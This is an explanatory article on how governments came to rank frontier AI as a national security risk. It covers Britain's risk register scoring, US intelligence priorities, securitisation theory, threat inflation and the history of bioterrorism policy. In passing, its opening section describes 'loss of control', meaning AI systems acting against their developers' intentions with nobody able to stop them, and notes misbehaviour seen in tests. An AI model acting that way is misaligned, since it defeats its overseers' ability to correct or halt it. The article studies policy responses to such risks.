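# How frontier AI risk became an official national security priority

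## What makes a risk an official national security priority

A risk is an official national security priority when a government ranks it among its security threats and uses directives, staff, money or special powers to address it. Governments have long treated war, terrorism and espionage this way. They later added pandemics, cyberattacks and power grid failures, and from 2023 some began to add frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies make. These models write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Unlike most listed threats, they are also commercial products.

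Officials name three dangers. Misuse risk is the danger that people use an AI model to do serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. Loss of control is the danger that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. The third danger is that a rival state gains the lead in the technology, and with it a military or economic advantage. A government may have reason to slow its AI companies down to prevent loss of control, but also to speed them up to keep a rival from taking the lead.

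All three are in dispute. Few serious harms from misuse have been recorded so far, and after an attack it is hard to establish how much the model added to what the attackers could have done without it. On loss of control, people disagree about whether misbehaviour in tests and isolated incidents foreshadows something that people could not stop, and forecasts of when AI systems might be capable enough for that differ by decades. On the danger from rival states, people disagree about how to measure a lead and what advantage it would bring. Developers also run many of the tests on their own models, see how customers use them and decide what to publish, so an official or sceptical academic who wants to check a claim often has to ask the company that made it.

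### Danger and rank

How dangerous a risk is and how high a government ranks it are separate questions, but people often use evidence about one to answer the other. In the UK's National Risk Register, a public list of the most serious risks facing the country, danger and rank sometimes change together and sometimes do not. Both fell in 2026, when disruption to Russian gas supplies left the register because, as Defence Online (2026) reported, Britain had reduced its dependence on that gas.

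The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gave a failure of the water supply the lowest impact score, 1 out of 5, while the 2026 register gives it the highest. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) attributes the change to further analysis, which pointed to much more significant effects on essential services than officials had anticipated. It cites no new weakness in the water system. If the new score is right, the 2025 score understated a danger that already existed.

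A high rank is therefore good evidence that officials became worried about a danger, but weaker evidence that they were right to worry. A danger may still be large even if officials rank it low or don't rank it at all.

Rank does at least leave traces that an outsider can look for. Five are useful:

1. An entry in a national security strategy, a threat assessment or a risk register.
2. A directive from the head of government, meaning a formal instruction that agencies have to carry out.
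3. A dedicated body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025.
4. Money and staff.
5. Exceptional measures, meaning powers or secrecy that a government would not normally apply to a commercial technology.

The signs differ in how much they demand of a government. A paragraph in a strategy commits it to very little, while a special power over a private company can lead to lawsuits and a fight in the legislature. A risk can be listed for years without any of the other signs, so the statement that a government "treats AI as a national security threat" could refer to a sentence in a published document or to a secret programme. Scholars call it securitisation when people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics, and by that standard the fifth sign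 matters most.

### How Britain scores a risk

The entries in the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, come from the classified National Security Risk Assessment. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), a department or other government organisation owns and assesses each risk in that document. Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the result.

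The owner starts by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The scenario is a planning tool rather than a prediction of what will probably happen. According to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), using the same rule for every risk stops assessors from comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another. The guidance also requires owners to base the scenario on background information such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent.

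Assessors then estimate likelihood, the chance that the scenario occurs at least once within a set period. For accidents and natural hazards, the period is five years, and assessors use data, modelling and expert analysis. For terrorism, cyberattacks and other malicious risks, the period is two years because these threats change faster. Assessors estimate the likelihood of malicious risks by considering the attackers' intent, their capability and the targets' vulnerability, and combining the three into one percentage.

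Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. In the method that the UK Government set out in 2025, assessors score each dimension from 0 to 5 and combine the results into a single number. These are the likelihood bands, with the 2025 indicators for two of the many kinds of harm:

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
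| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Each extra point on the likelihood scale means an event is about five times as likely, and each extra point on the cost scale means it would cost ten times as much. The top likelihood score starts at 25% because all the events in the assessment are fairly unlikely. Assessors also rate their confidence in each score, which the register shows as lines extending from the dot on an entry's chart. To avoid revealing details of the most sensitive risks, the government plots them in groups, with each group at its average position.

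### One entry, worked through

The new entries for 2026 include a cyberattack on data infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the scenario and its scores. Attackers hit one or more British colocation data centres, where many organisations keep their servers, and steal customer data, intellectual property and operational details. Disaster recovery would take days to weeks, and restoring the information could take years.

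Because this is a malicious risk, assessors estimate its likelihood over two years. They put the chance at 5–25%, which scores 4, and rate the impact as moderate, which scores 3. These scores place the attack in the third row (impact) and fourth column (likelihood) of the matrix. The UK Government's 2026 guide puts the register's general cyberattack entry, number 11, in the same cell, along with six other risks.

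Infosecurity Magazine writes that the scenario could cause mass casualties, with "up to 200" deaths. Its figures for deaths, casualties and cost all match the upper limits of the band for an impact score of 3. The death figure therefore appears to describe the band and should not be read as an estimate for this particular attack.

A pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill scores 5 for impact, two points more than the cyberattack, and 4 for likelihood, the same as the cyberattack. The same likelihood score represents a lower range of annual probability for the pandemic, because its likelihood is assessed over five years and the cyberattack's over two. If the chance stays constant from year to year, 5–25% over five years is only about 1–6% a year, while 5–25% over two years is roughly 2.5–13% a year.

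Some entries are far less certain than a single dot on the matrix suggests. For example, officials added the risk of a widespread digital outage after the global IT failure of July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine reports that its likelihood ranges from 1% to over 25% and its impact from moderate to catastrophic, which covers more than a third of the matrix.

The scores alone also do not determine which risks the government highlights. Its guide lists the "most significant" risks, with likelihood and impact as the stated criteria. The list includes cyberattack, which scores 3 and 4, but omits two risks, numbers 30b and 48, that have the same impact score and a higher likelihood. The government evidently applies some judgement about what matters after scoring the risks.

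### AI has an entry and no score

The matrix holds acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response. British officials instead class AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antibiotic resistance. Chronic risks are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The examples in the 2025 register were mild. AI might increase misinformation and disinformation or, if handled poorly, make the economy less competitive.

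A companion document, the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, has a fuller account. It was still classified in January 2025, but the government has since published it. It covers 26 risks and gives none of them a probability, on the ground that such estimates work less well for systemic, enduring problems. Officials reviewed the literature, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks might trigger one another.

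Their AI assessment concentrates on frontier AI, which they describe as "highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks". Misuse gets the most attention of the three dangers. The officials mention disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material and easier entry for new cyberattackers, and a diagram links frontier AI to the design of bioweapons. They include a possible arms race between states among the longer-term uncertainties. They don't mention loss of control by name, but they do list biased decisions, privacy, copyright and lost jobs, so the entry reads as a survey of what AI might do to a country, with security as one part.

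The British government does record loss of control as a risk elsewhere. In February 2026 an MP asked whether it would be in the next National Risk Register. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the reply from Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, who said that the science and technology department keeps a separate AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios. He did not promise an entry in the national register or rule one out. When the new edition came out in July, the guide's account of what officials had added did not mention loss of control.

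Jarvis gave no reason of principle. The scoring method is at most part of the explanation. An owner must build the scenario on intelligence, data or precedent, and a large-scale loss of control has no precedent. But the register scores a nuclear miscalculation between other states at 4 for impact and 3 for likelihood, though no such nuclear exchange has ever happened. It also scores a pandemic from an unidentified pathogen, although in that case officials can draw on COVID-19 and influenza. Officials can put numbers on an unprecedented event when they choose to, and they have so far kept any such numbers for AI out of the public matrix.

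AI still affects the matrix indirectly. At every update, risk owners must show how chronic risks, including AI, worsen acute ones. In the 2026 guide, the UK Government notes that AI can automate cyberattacks and make them faster and easier to launch. In the scoring of malicious risks, that would count as greater capability and so raise the likelihood. The register doesn't show how much of the cyberattack's likelihood score of 4 is due to AI. The bands are also so wide that if AI doubled the chance of an attack from 8% to 16%, the score would still be 4.

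### How the United States sets intelligence priorities

American intelligence agencies instead rank the subjects on which the government wants information. President George W. Bush ordered the present system, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, in a February 2003 directive. The NSA's *NIPF* (2003), an article for agency staff, describes the framework's core as a matrix that links intelligence issues to specific places or organisations. One cell might pair weapons proliferation with a particular country.

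The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls the framework "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for managing US intelligence, because officials use it to choose what to collect and to allocate resources. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, sets the rules in a directive titled *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*. Under the directive, the agencies must act on the priorities, and ODNI evaluates how well they respond.

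A high place in this framework means that officials want information about a subject. They could want a great deal of intelligence about a rival's AI laboratories while thinking an AI catastrophe improbable, and the British method would score those two judgements very differently. The government also does not publish the completed matrix, so outsiders cannot look up where AI stands.

The Annual Threat Assessment is a public report written in prose. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) reports that the March 2026 edition places AI under technological challenges, next to quantum computing. The headline of Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) is stronger than the article, which describes AI as "a major subtheme" that comes up in connection with combat and economic competitiveness. Disinformation, which is prominent in the British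 analysis, is absent. *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) stresses that China is the leading competitor. By these accounts, the Americans emphasize the danger from rival states and the British emphasize misuse, so the first of the five signs can be present in two countries whose officials have different worries.

Entries and scores show where a government has placed AI, but very little about how it got there. The evidence for that comes from theories of how threats gain acceptance, the histories of earlier threats, test results and incidents, AI companies' statements, records of who advised and lobbied whom, directives and budgets, and surveys of the people all this was meant to persuade.

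## Theory: how an issue comes to be treated as a security threat

Political scientists' best-known explanation of how governments come to treat an issue as a security threat is securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It grew out of an argument over whether poverty, gender equality and the environment should count as security issues. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, recount that Wæver criticised scholars who wanted to widen the term because he thought they had not considered how the language of security, which divides people into "us" and "them", would affect the politics of those fields.

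Securitisation theorists explain why an issue is given priority, but they do not try to establish whether the danger is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that a successful securitisation shows only that somebody persuasively portrayed an issue as a threat to survival.

### From a claim to an exceptional measure

The process starts when a securitising actor claims that something threatens the survival of a referent object and that delay would be fatal. The actor is a person or body, usually one whose position lends the claim weight, such as a president, a minister or a general. The referent object is the thing that must survive. Traditionally that was the state, but it can also be an economy, a culture or humanity. Making this claim is called a securitising move, and it is not enough on its own for the issue to be treated as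 a security threat.

When an actor claims that an issue is a security threat, an audience decides whether to accept the claim. Depending on the political system and the measure proposed, the audience may be the public, a legislature, a cabinet or a ruling party. If it accepts the claim, the actor can take exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency spending or limits on rights, that the audience would have refused for an ordinary problem.

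The American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 fits this sequence well. President George W. Bush was the main actor and the American people were the referent object. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes how the Bush administration presented the attacks as part of a wider threat from "terror", not from al-Qaeda alone. Congress authorised force in 2001 and again, for Iraq, in 2002. The executive also gained domestic powers that might otherwise have met more resistance.

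Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde treat the claim that an issue is a security threat as a speech act, a philosophical term for words that perform an action, as "I promise" creates an obligation. Speech acts can fail, but a security claim is more likely to succeed if the speaker has standing with the audience and follows the expected form by describing a threat, a point of no return and a way out. It also helps if the alleged threat resembles things people already fear, such as tanks.

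### Audiences, circumstances and routine work

The three authors held that the audience decides whether an issue becomes a security matter, but they wrote little about who belongs to the audience or how it decides. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* identifies this as the part of the theory that most needs development. *Agents without agency*, a synthesis of 32 empirical studies, argues that theorists should treat the audience as an active participant that helps shape what counts as a security matter. On that view, an audience can accept a different threat from the one it heard about. For example, a legislator who hears that AI endangers humanity might agree that AI is a security matter but conclude that China is the threat.

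The political scientist Thierry Balzacq rebuilt the theory on three assumptions: that the audience is central, that what a speaker can achieve depends on circumstances the speaker can also affect, and that a *dispositif* (an apparatus of laws, tools, institutions and habits) shapes what everyone involved does. In a 2005 article he had also argued that some dangers do harm regardless of what anyone says about them, so a claim persuades more easily when events support it. An incident and a speech can therefore both help persuade an audience, and a researcher who studies only the speech will overestimate its effect.

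Didier Bigo, a French scholar of policing and borders, argues that police forces, border agencies and intelligence services turn issues into security threats through routine work, and he pays almost no attention to speeches. These agencies compile watch lists, write profiles, exchange data and compete for budgets. European agencies came to handle migration with tools they already used against crime and terrorism, and migrants became a security matter without any single dramatic declaration. The professionals' authority rests partly on their claim to know things the public cannot check.

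The regular scoring behind Britain's National Risk Register fits Bigo's account, in which officials define threats through routine work, much better than an account centred on leaders' speeches. So does the work of an office that tests whether AI models can help with bioweapons, decides which answers count as dangerous and sends its results to ministers. Such an office may have been defining the problem for years before a minister gives a speech about it.

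### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

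Most of the theory's elements are easy to find here. The signatories are the securitising actors, and their standing comes from their expertise and, for the executives, from making the technology. Humanity is the only plausible referent object, given the word "extinction", though the sentence does not name it. The threat to survival is explicit. Urgency is only implied by the word "priority", since the sentence sets no deadline. It also names no audience, though "global" suggests governments in general.

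The statement's signatories do not ask for a law, treaty, agency, budget or pause. Because they propose no exceptional measure for an audience to accept or refuse, the statement is a securitising move but not yet securitisation. Its brevity probably helped attract signatures, because people who disagreed about what governments should do could still agree on a single sentence.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement more strongly, as threat-based macrosecuritisation, meaning securitisation in which the thing under threat is humanity as a whole. They base this on the word "extinction", on what they read as a call for urgent action, and on the comparison with nuclear war, which has led governments to take exceptional measures in the past. But they classify a text by its language, and this language can be read in more than one way. Governments prepare for nuclear war with secrecy and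 standing forces but for pandemics largely through public health, and the signatories do not say which approach they have in mind. The statement also names no enemy, and "mitigating" a "risk" is how people describe a problem they expect to manage over time.

The statement also came too late to explain why the British government first acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI. Hobson and Corry cite a Guardian report of 25 May 2023, five days before the statement, that the prime minister's office had done so. They also note that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met leaders of the AI industry to discuss such risks. A public appeal can follow persuasion that began in private, so its publication date is a poor guide to who influenced whom.

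### Other explanations

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains how issues reached the agenda in Washington, and its explanation doesn't require anyone to believe that survival is at stake. Kingdon distinguished problems, proposals and politics. Officials notice some problems and overlook others. Specialists work on proposals for years, often with no particular crisis in mind. Elections and shifts in public mood happen independently of both. Occasionally the three come together and a policy window opens. People whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs then attach their existing proposals to the problem in the news, and they have to act quickly because the window soon closes.

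Peter Haas defined an epistemic community in 1992 as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. In his account, officials turn to such networks when they face a technical problem they do not understand, and the experts' influence lasts longer if they take posts inside government. AI complicates this account because prominent experts disagree in public about the danger. If officials listened to one network and not another, something other than expertise must explain the choice.

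The simplest explanation is that the danger grew and officials responded. AI models did become far more capable between 2023 and 2026, which gives this explanation an advantage over any theory that leaves the technology out. But it generously assumes that officials gather evidence, debate it and act on what they learn. A chapter published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, rejects this assumption for American defence policy, arguing that estimates of danger are "more servants of policy preferences than their cause".

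### Threat inflation

That chapter is about threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. A speaker can do this without lying, for example by describing a terrible possibility and leaving out how improbable it is. The Cato Institute illustrates this with someone who warns beginners on an easy slope in New Hampshire about avalanches, citing stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Every story may be true, but the beginners will still be far more afraid than they should be. The chapter also concedes that prudent warning and inflation can be hard to tell apart, especially when warning is the speaker's job.

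The explanation of why people inflate threats comes from the economics of interest groups. Finding out how serious a foreign danger is takes effort, and most citizens gain nothing by it. An agency or company whose income depends on the answer has every reason to gather the facts, hire experts and make its case. Policy then depends on how costs and benefits are distributed:

- If a response benefits a few organised groups and costs everyone else a little, governments tend to adopt expensive and aggressive policies.
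- If the costs fall on a few groups and the benefits are thinly spread, they tend to do little.
- If both costs and benefits are concentrated, there is an open fight and a more balanced result.
- If neither is concentrated, indifference is likely.

Military spending on AI benefits contractors and agencies, while each taxpayer pays little. Strict limits on frontier models would cost a few wealthy companies a great deal, and the benefits would be spread thinly across the public. Warnings about a race with China should therefore turn into policy more readily than warnings about extinction, unless the largest companies expect the limits to hurt their smaller competitors more than it hurts them.

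Rosenberg, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that politicians and officials usually face worse consequences for understating a threat than for overstating it, and that an agency set up to deal with one threat has a reason to keep it looking serious. As a counterexample, she cites Mitt Romney, who in 2012 called Russia the greatest geopolitical threat to the United States. Barack Obama mocked him for it in a debate, and the remark hurt him politically.

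Rosenberg reserves the term threat inflation for people who knowingly exaggerate to persuade. When people believe a threat is massive and appeal to fear to get action, she calls it threat emphasis. A sincere scientist who greatly overestimates the danger from AI is not inflating it by her definition, but may well be by the Cato definition. The difference matters because outsiders can compare a claim with the evidence but can seldom tell what the speaker believed. Records sometimes make this clear years later, as with the memo Donald Rumsfeld wrote during the Iraq War telling his staff to "keep elevating the threat".

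Presenting an issue as a security threat can still do some harm when leaders act in good faith. In 1947 President Harry Truman won aid for Greece and Turkey by warning that communism was a global danger. His Republican opponents then asked why he was not doing more against the communists in China. To protect his programme for Europe, he approved money for the Chinese Nationalists in 1948, although he had compared such aid to "pouring money down a rat hole".

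### What each explanation would lead one to observe

| Explanation | Why the rank rises | What one would observe in the AI case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securitisation | An audience accepts that survival is at stake | Survival claims come first, identifiable audiences accept them, and officials cite them to justify exceptional measures |
| Routine security work (Bigo) | Agencies absorb the issue into existing work | Test programmes, units and data-sharing precede the speeches, and each agency describes AI in terms of its own job |
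| Policy windows (Kingdon) | An event or election lets advocates push ready-made proposals | Activity comes in bursts, the proposals are older than the events, and attention soon fades |
| Epistemic communities (Haas) | Uncertain officials turn to a network of experts | The network's members take government posts, its concepts enter official texts, and governments it advises adopt similar policies |
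| Incentives to inflate threats | Politicians, agencies or companies gain from alarm | Claims exceed the evidence in directions that suit the speaker, and alarm persists after reassuring results |
| Growing danger | Officials respond to evidence | Rank rises after worrying results and falls after reassuring ones, and officials with different interests reach similar conclusions |

A rise in official attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would fit every row, because the release showed what the technology could do, opened a policy window, led officials to listen to experts and gave agencies a reason to ask for money. A rise after any other major incident would fit every row for the same reasons.

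Cases in which the explanations predict different outcomes are more useful. If a new government changes AI's rank while the evidence stays the same, politics explains much of the change. If a reassuring test result leads officials to lower the rank, incentives are probably weaker than the Cato chapter suggests. But when the rank changes and the danger does not, the cause may be further analysis rather than persuasion, as it was with Britain's water supply.

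According to the Cato Institute, the public depends mainly on the government for information about threats, because few others can afford to monitor foreign missiles. With frontier AI, the government itself has to get that information from the companies. They could overstate a danger to make their products look powerful or understate it to avoid regulation, so judging their claims requires knowing which interest was stronger at the time.

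### Sears on why great powers fail to protect humanity

There is no world government to adopt measures on humanity's behalf, so people who claim that humanity is in danger have to persuade states. The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied why they so often fail. He defended his dissertation on the subject in October 2022 (Lecavalier, 2023), and a memorial post, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces its abstract.

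Sears argues that the great powers decide whether macrosecuritisation succeeds, and that two stories compete for their leaders' attention. In the first, the danger threatens everyone and states must restrain themselves together, while in the second, a rival threatens the nation and the remedy is strength. The May 2023 statement is an example of the first, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, with its warnings about China, is an example of the second. When leaders accept the national story, they fear the rival more than the shared danger, and macrosecuritisation fails. According to Sears, which story they accept is influenced by the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of the domestic groups promoting each story to the state, and what leaders believe about the threat.

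Sears's main evidence is three case studies: the attempt to place atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI from 2014. In the atomic case, the United States proposed an international authority in 1946 but wanted to keep its bombs until controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears, returns to this episode. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, says that Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people widely recognised the danger, institutions had grown up around the bomb that made it hard to give up. The author thinks the same could happen with AI.

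The biological weapons case is supposed to show that success is possible, since the great powers agreed to ban a whole class of weapons. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, doubts that it counts as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells instead argue that states first gave up these weapons on national security grounds and negotiated the convention afterwards, and that the United States wanted to keep the technology from its adversaries. If so, the national security narrative helped produce an agreement that benefited everyone.

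They see a similar possibility with AI. The US government might make companies protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from Chinese theft. Its motive would be rivalry, but the same safeguards would make it harder for terrorists to obtain the model. A race to build military AI would have the opposite effect, so they think the particular threat and measure matter more than whose survival the speaker says is at stake.

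The thesis that macrosecuritisation fails when the great powers do not agree is also close to circular, since their agreement is most of what success would consist of. The explanation therefore has to come from the three influences, and it is hard to separate their effects with only three detailed cases. The results of a wider comparison depend on how one defines the cases. According to Belfield, Sears counted nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter among the dangers on which the great powers did agree, but *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) treats nuclear weapons as one issue and finds no success at all. Belfield also suggests that Sears should have considered the limits on missile defences that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in 1972 despite their rivalry.

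Unlike later writers, Sears finished his dissertation before the release of ChatGPT. The AI policy that followed is a fair test of his theory because he could not have adjusted the theory to fit it. If he is right, rivalry between the United States and China should push official policy towards the national story and limit cooperation on shared dangers. If the two countries reached a lasting agreement on loss of control that required substantial sacrifices, while their rivalry was still intense, that would be strong evidence against his theory.

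Hobson and Corry question the goal of protecting humanity as a whole. They ask who gets to define humanity and choose the measures that protect it, and they fear that a powerful group of states could pursue its own interests while claiming to act for everyone. The language of security developed around states and their enemies, and Hobson and Corry doubt that people can apply it to the whole planet without still thinking in those terms.

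### Can securitisation theory be wrong?

If a government takes emergency powers over AI companies, a securitisation theorist can say that the audience accepted the claim that AI is a security threat. If the government does nothing, the theorist can say that the audience rejected the claim or that the speaker lacked standing. Because the theory can fit either outcome, it does not explain why one happened rather than the other. To test it, a researcher would have to name the audience and define acceptance before looking at what the government did.

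Researchers have not agreed on such rules. Stritzel (2007) complains that the theory has been applied in contradictory ways and quotes Wæver's own remark that the empirical studies follow no standard format. Some defenders would answer that the theory is a framework for describing events and makes no causal predictions. That position is coherent, but a purely descriptive framework cannot compete with the other explanations in the table.

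Researchers have also paid too little attention to failures, a gap Ruzicka addresses in *Failed securitization*. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* partly attributes the lack of convincing explanations to this gap. Nearly all issues that became priorities were first the subject of alarming speeches, but such speeches are also often followed by inaction. The Cato Institute's chapter describes alarmism as a regular feature of American policy debate that rarely works. Learning whether speeches matter therefore requires comparing the warnings that governments took up with those they ignored.

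Acceptance is hard to observe even with a clear definition. In a 2008 study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq, Paul Roe distinguished the moral support of the public from the formal support of a body whose approval the government needs. Tony Blair won the vote in Parliament while much of the public remained opposed. Recorded votes and budgets are evidence of formal support, and polls are weaker evidence of moral support. Secret measures may leave no evidence of either. In a presidential system, the president may first be the audience who must accept the claim and later the actor who repeats it to the public.

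Scholars also disagree on whether exceptional measures have to follow. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde require only that the claim gain enough support to make emergency measures justifiable, whether or not a government adopts them. Rita Floyd, a British scholar of security ethics, requires somebody in power to change their behaviour and cite the threat as justification. Other scholars distinguish threats, which call for defence and may justify secrecy, from risks, which call for precautions and safety margins that a government can maintain for decades.

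Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the last distinction to 25 American texts and speeches on AI. In President Biden's executive order of October 2023, they coded 20.32% of passages as regulation and 1.60% as militarisation. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, regulation accounted for 3.34% and militarisation for 10.67%, and the text mentioned China 696 times. They suggest that each body's mandate shapes its language, but they cannot rule out the influence of the party in power. Their figures measure vocabulary, and a text can be full of security language yet ask for few exceptional measures. They point out, for example, that the order's duty to report on training and test results would be ordinary regulation in aviation or pharmaceuticals.

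Doubts about the theory go beyond these measurement problems. Baele and Jalea (2022) describe a period of questioning, "if not outright doubt", among scholars. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Stacie Goddard and Ronald Krebs call the theory's basic claims powerful but find it theoretically underdeveloped and too little concerned with politics. Other critics argued that the theory is racist in its foundations. Wæver and Buzan (2020) responded in *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, accusing these critics of misquotation and unsupported claims.

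### Whether securitisation is desirable

Wæver generally prefers desecuritisation, the return of an issue from security handling to ordinary politics. To him, treating a problem as a security matter is a failure to deal with it by normal means. Ordinary politics is slow, but opponents can speak, courts can intervene and voters can change their minds. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, reports that critics associate security handling with a stronger executive, secrecy, state violence and the suspension of individual rights. Wæver worries about how governments use the extra freedom they are given, even when the threat is real.

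Floyd thinks that securitisation is sometimes right. In *The Morality of Security* (2019) she adapts the tradition of just war theory, which sets out when a state may fight and how. To begin securitisation justly, an actor must meet five conditions:

1. An objective threat to survival exists.
2. The thing under threat deserves protection, which for Floyd depends on whether it serves basic human needs.
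3. The actor sincerely intends to protect it.
4. The expected good outweighs the expected harm.
5. Securitisation has a reasonable chance of success compared with the alternatives.

Further conditions require the measures to address only that threat, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. Once the threat has passed, the actor must desecuritise, or stop treating the issue as a security threat.

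In the case of AI, humanity easily meets Floyd's condition that whatever is being protected must deserve protection. Sincerity is harder to establish, for the same reasons that it is hard to draw Rosenberg's line between threat emphasis and threat inflation. The hardest condition to meet is the first, that an objective threat to survival exists, because experts dispute whether AI poses one. Floyd's critics would add that governments rarely have to meet such conditions before they use emergency powers. But her conditions do allow for a case in which ordinary politics would be too slow to prevent a catastrophe, which fits badly with Wæver's preference for ordinary politics. Someone who thinks AI might be such a case has much more reason to accept some of the dangers Wæver describes than someone who expects AI to develop slowly enough for legislatures and courts to keep up.

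## Historical cases: bioterrorism, cyberattack and climate change

Other disputed dangers became national security priorities in the United States before frontier AI did. Bioterrorism and cyberattack gained that status in the 1990s and have largely kept it. Climate change gained it more slowly after 2007, and a new president took most of it away in 2025. In each case, people warned of the danger for years before the government did much, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of events.

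### Early warnings about bioterrorism

In the early 1990s most American officials associated biological weapons with the Soviet Union and Iraq, and terrorists with bombs and guns. Wright (2006), in *Terrorists and biological weapons*, uses government papers, memoirs, press coverage and interviews with nine participants to trace how officials came to link terrorists with biological weapons. Wright is critical of the resulting policy, and her interviewees controlled how she quoted them. But she also records objections that officials and specialists raised at the time, which the press largely ignored.

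The warnings about bioterrorism came from a small group, most of whom knew one another. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in biology who advised the Pentagon, asked the White House in 1990 what would happen if Iraq used germs against American civilians. Frank Young, who ran emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service, helped organise a 1993 exercise that simulated an anthrax attack on a subway, and concluded that the country's civilian defences were "woefully inadequate". The group also included Richard Danzig, the undersecretary of the Navy, who arranged briefings for Pentagon colleagues, and Richard Clarke, who handled terrorism on the National Security Council staff. Senior Pentagon officials thought the threat was hypothetical, and the group achieved no major change in policy or funding until 1995.

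Bioterrorism had little historical precedent. A survey of 269 alleged uses of biological agents in the twentieth century found only five cases in which terrorists had used them or tried to. People were harmed in only one of the five, when a cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella, and nobody died.

Lederberg and his allies instead based their argument on what germs could do and how poorly the country would cope. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, calculated that an aircraft spreading 100 kilograms of anthrax on a clear, calm night could kill between one and three million people. The calculation assumed highly efficient delivery, and the report was almost entirely about states. The security analyst Jeffrey Simon later cited the calculation to support a warning about terrorists.

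### The Tokyo attack and The Cobra Event

In March 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and making about a thousand ill. Investigators learned that the cult had also tried several times to spread anthrax. Paul Pillar, then a senior analyst at the CIA's Counterterrorism Center, recalled that interest in chemical and biological terrorism "just ballooned" afterwards.

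Lederberg thought the cult had crossed a threshold and that others would follow. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist, drew nearly the opposite lesson, because the cult's germ attacks had failed even though it had about $1 billion and some 20 scientists with graduate degrees. *Anthrax revisited* attributes the failure to the cult's choice of a weakened anthrax strain that vets use to vaccinate animals. Although the most frequently cited precedent for bioterrorism was good evidence that some group wanted to carry out such an attack, it was therefore poor evidence that such a group could.

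President Bill Clinton signed a secret counterterrorism directive, PDD-39, that June. Clarke had proposed a clause giving the "highest priority" to defence against terrorists with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Some officials found the wording odd, since terrorists had mostly used bombs and guns, but according to Clarke nobody objected. In the Senate, Sam Nunn had his staff report on whether the government could cope with such an attack rather than how likely one was. Congress was still reluctant to pay and authorised only $42.6 million for domestic preparedness in 1996.

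Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, published in November 1997, is about a scientist who infects New York with a hybrid of smallpox and an insect virus. Danzig had encouraged Preston and helped him gain access to government officials. Young had advised him, as had Bill Patrick, a former developer of biological weapons for the US Army. In December the genetics entrepreneur Craig Venter recommended the book to Clinton, who read it and urged officials and members of Congress to do the same. Clinton may therefore have seen the story as an outsider's warning, although members of his own administration had helped to shape it.

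The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) traces the administration's biological defence efforts to the period after Clinton read the novel. This probably gives the novel too much credit, since Clarke describes Clinton in his memoir as already talking "incessantly" in 1995 about terrorists attacking a city with such weapons.

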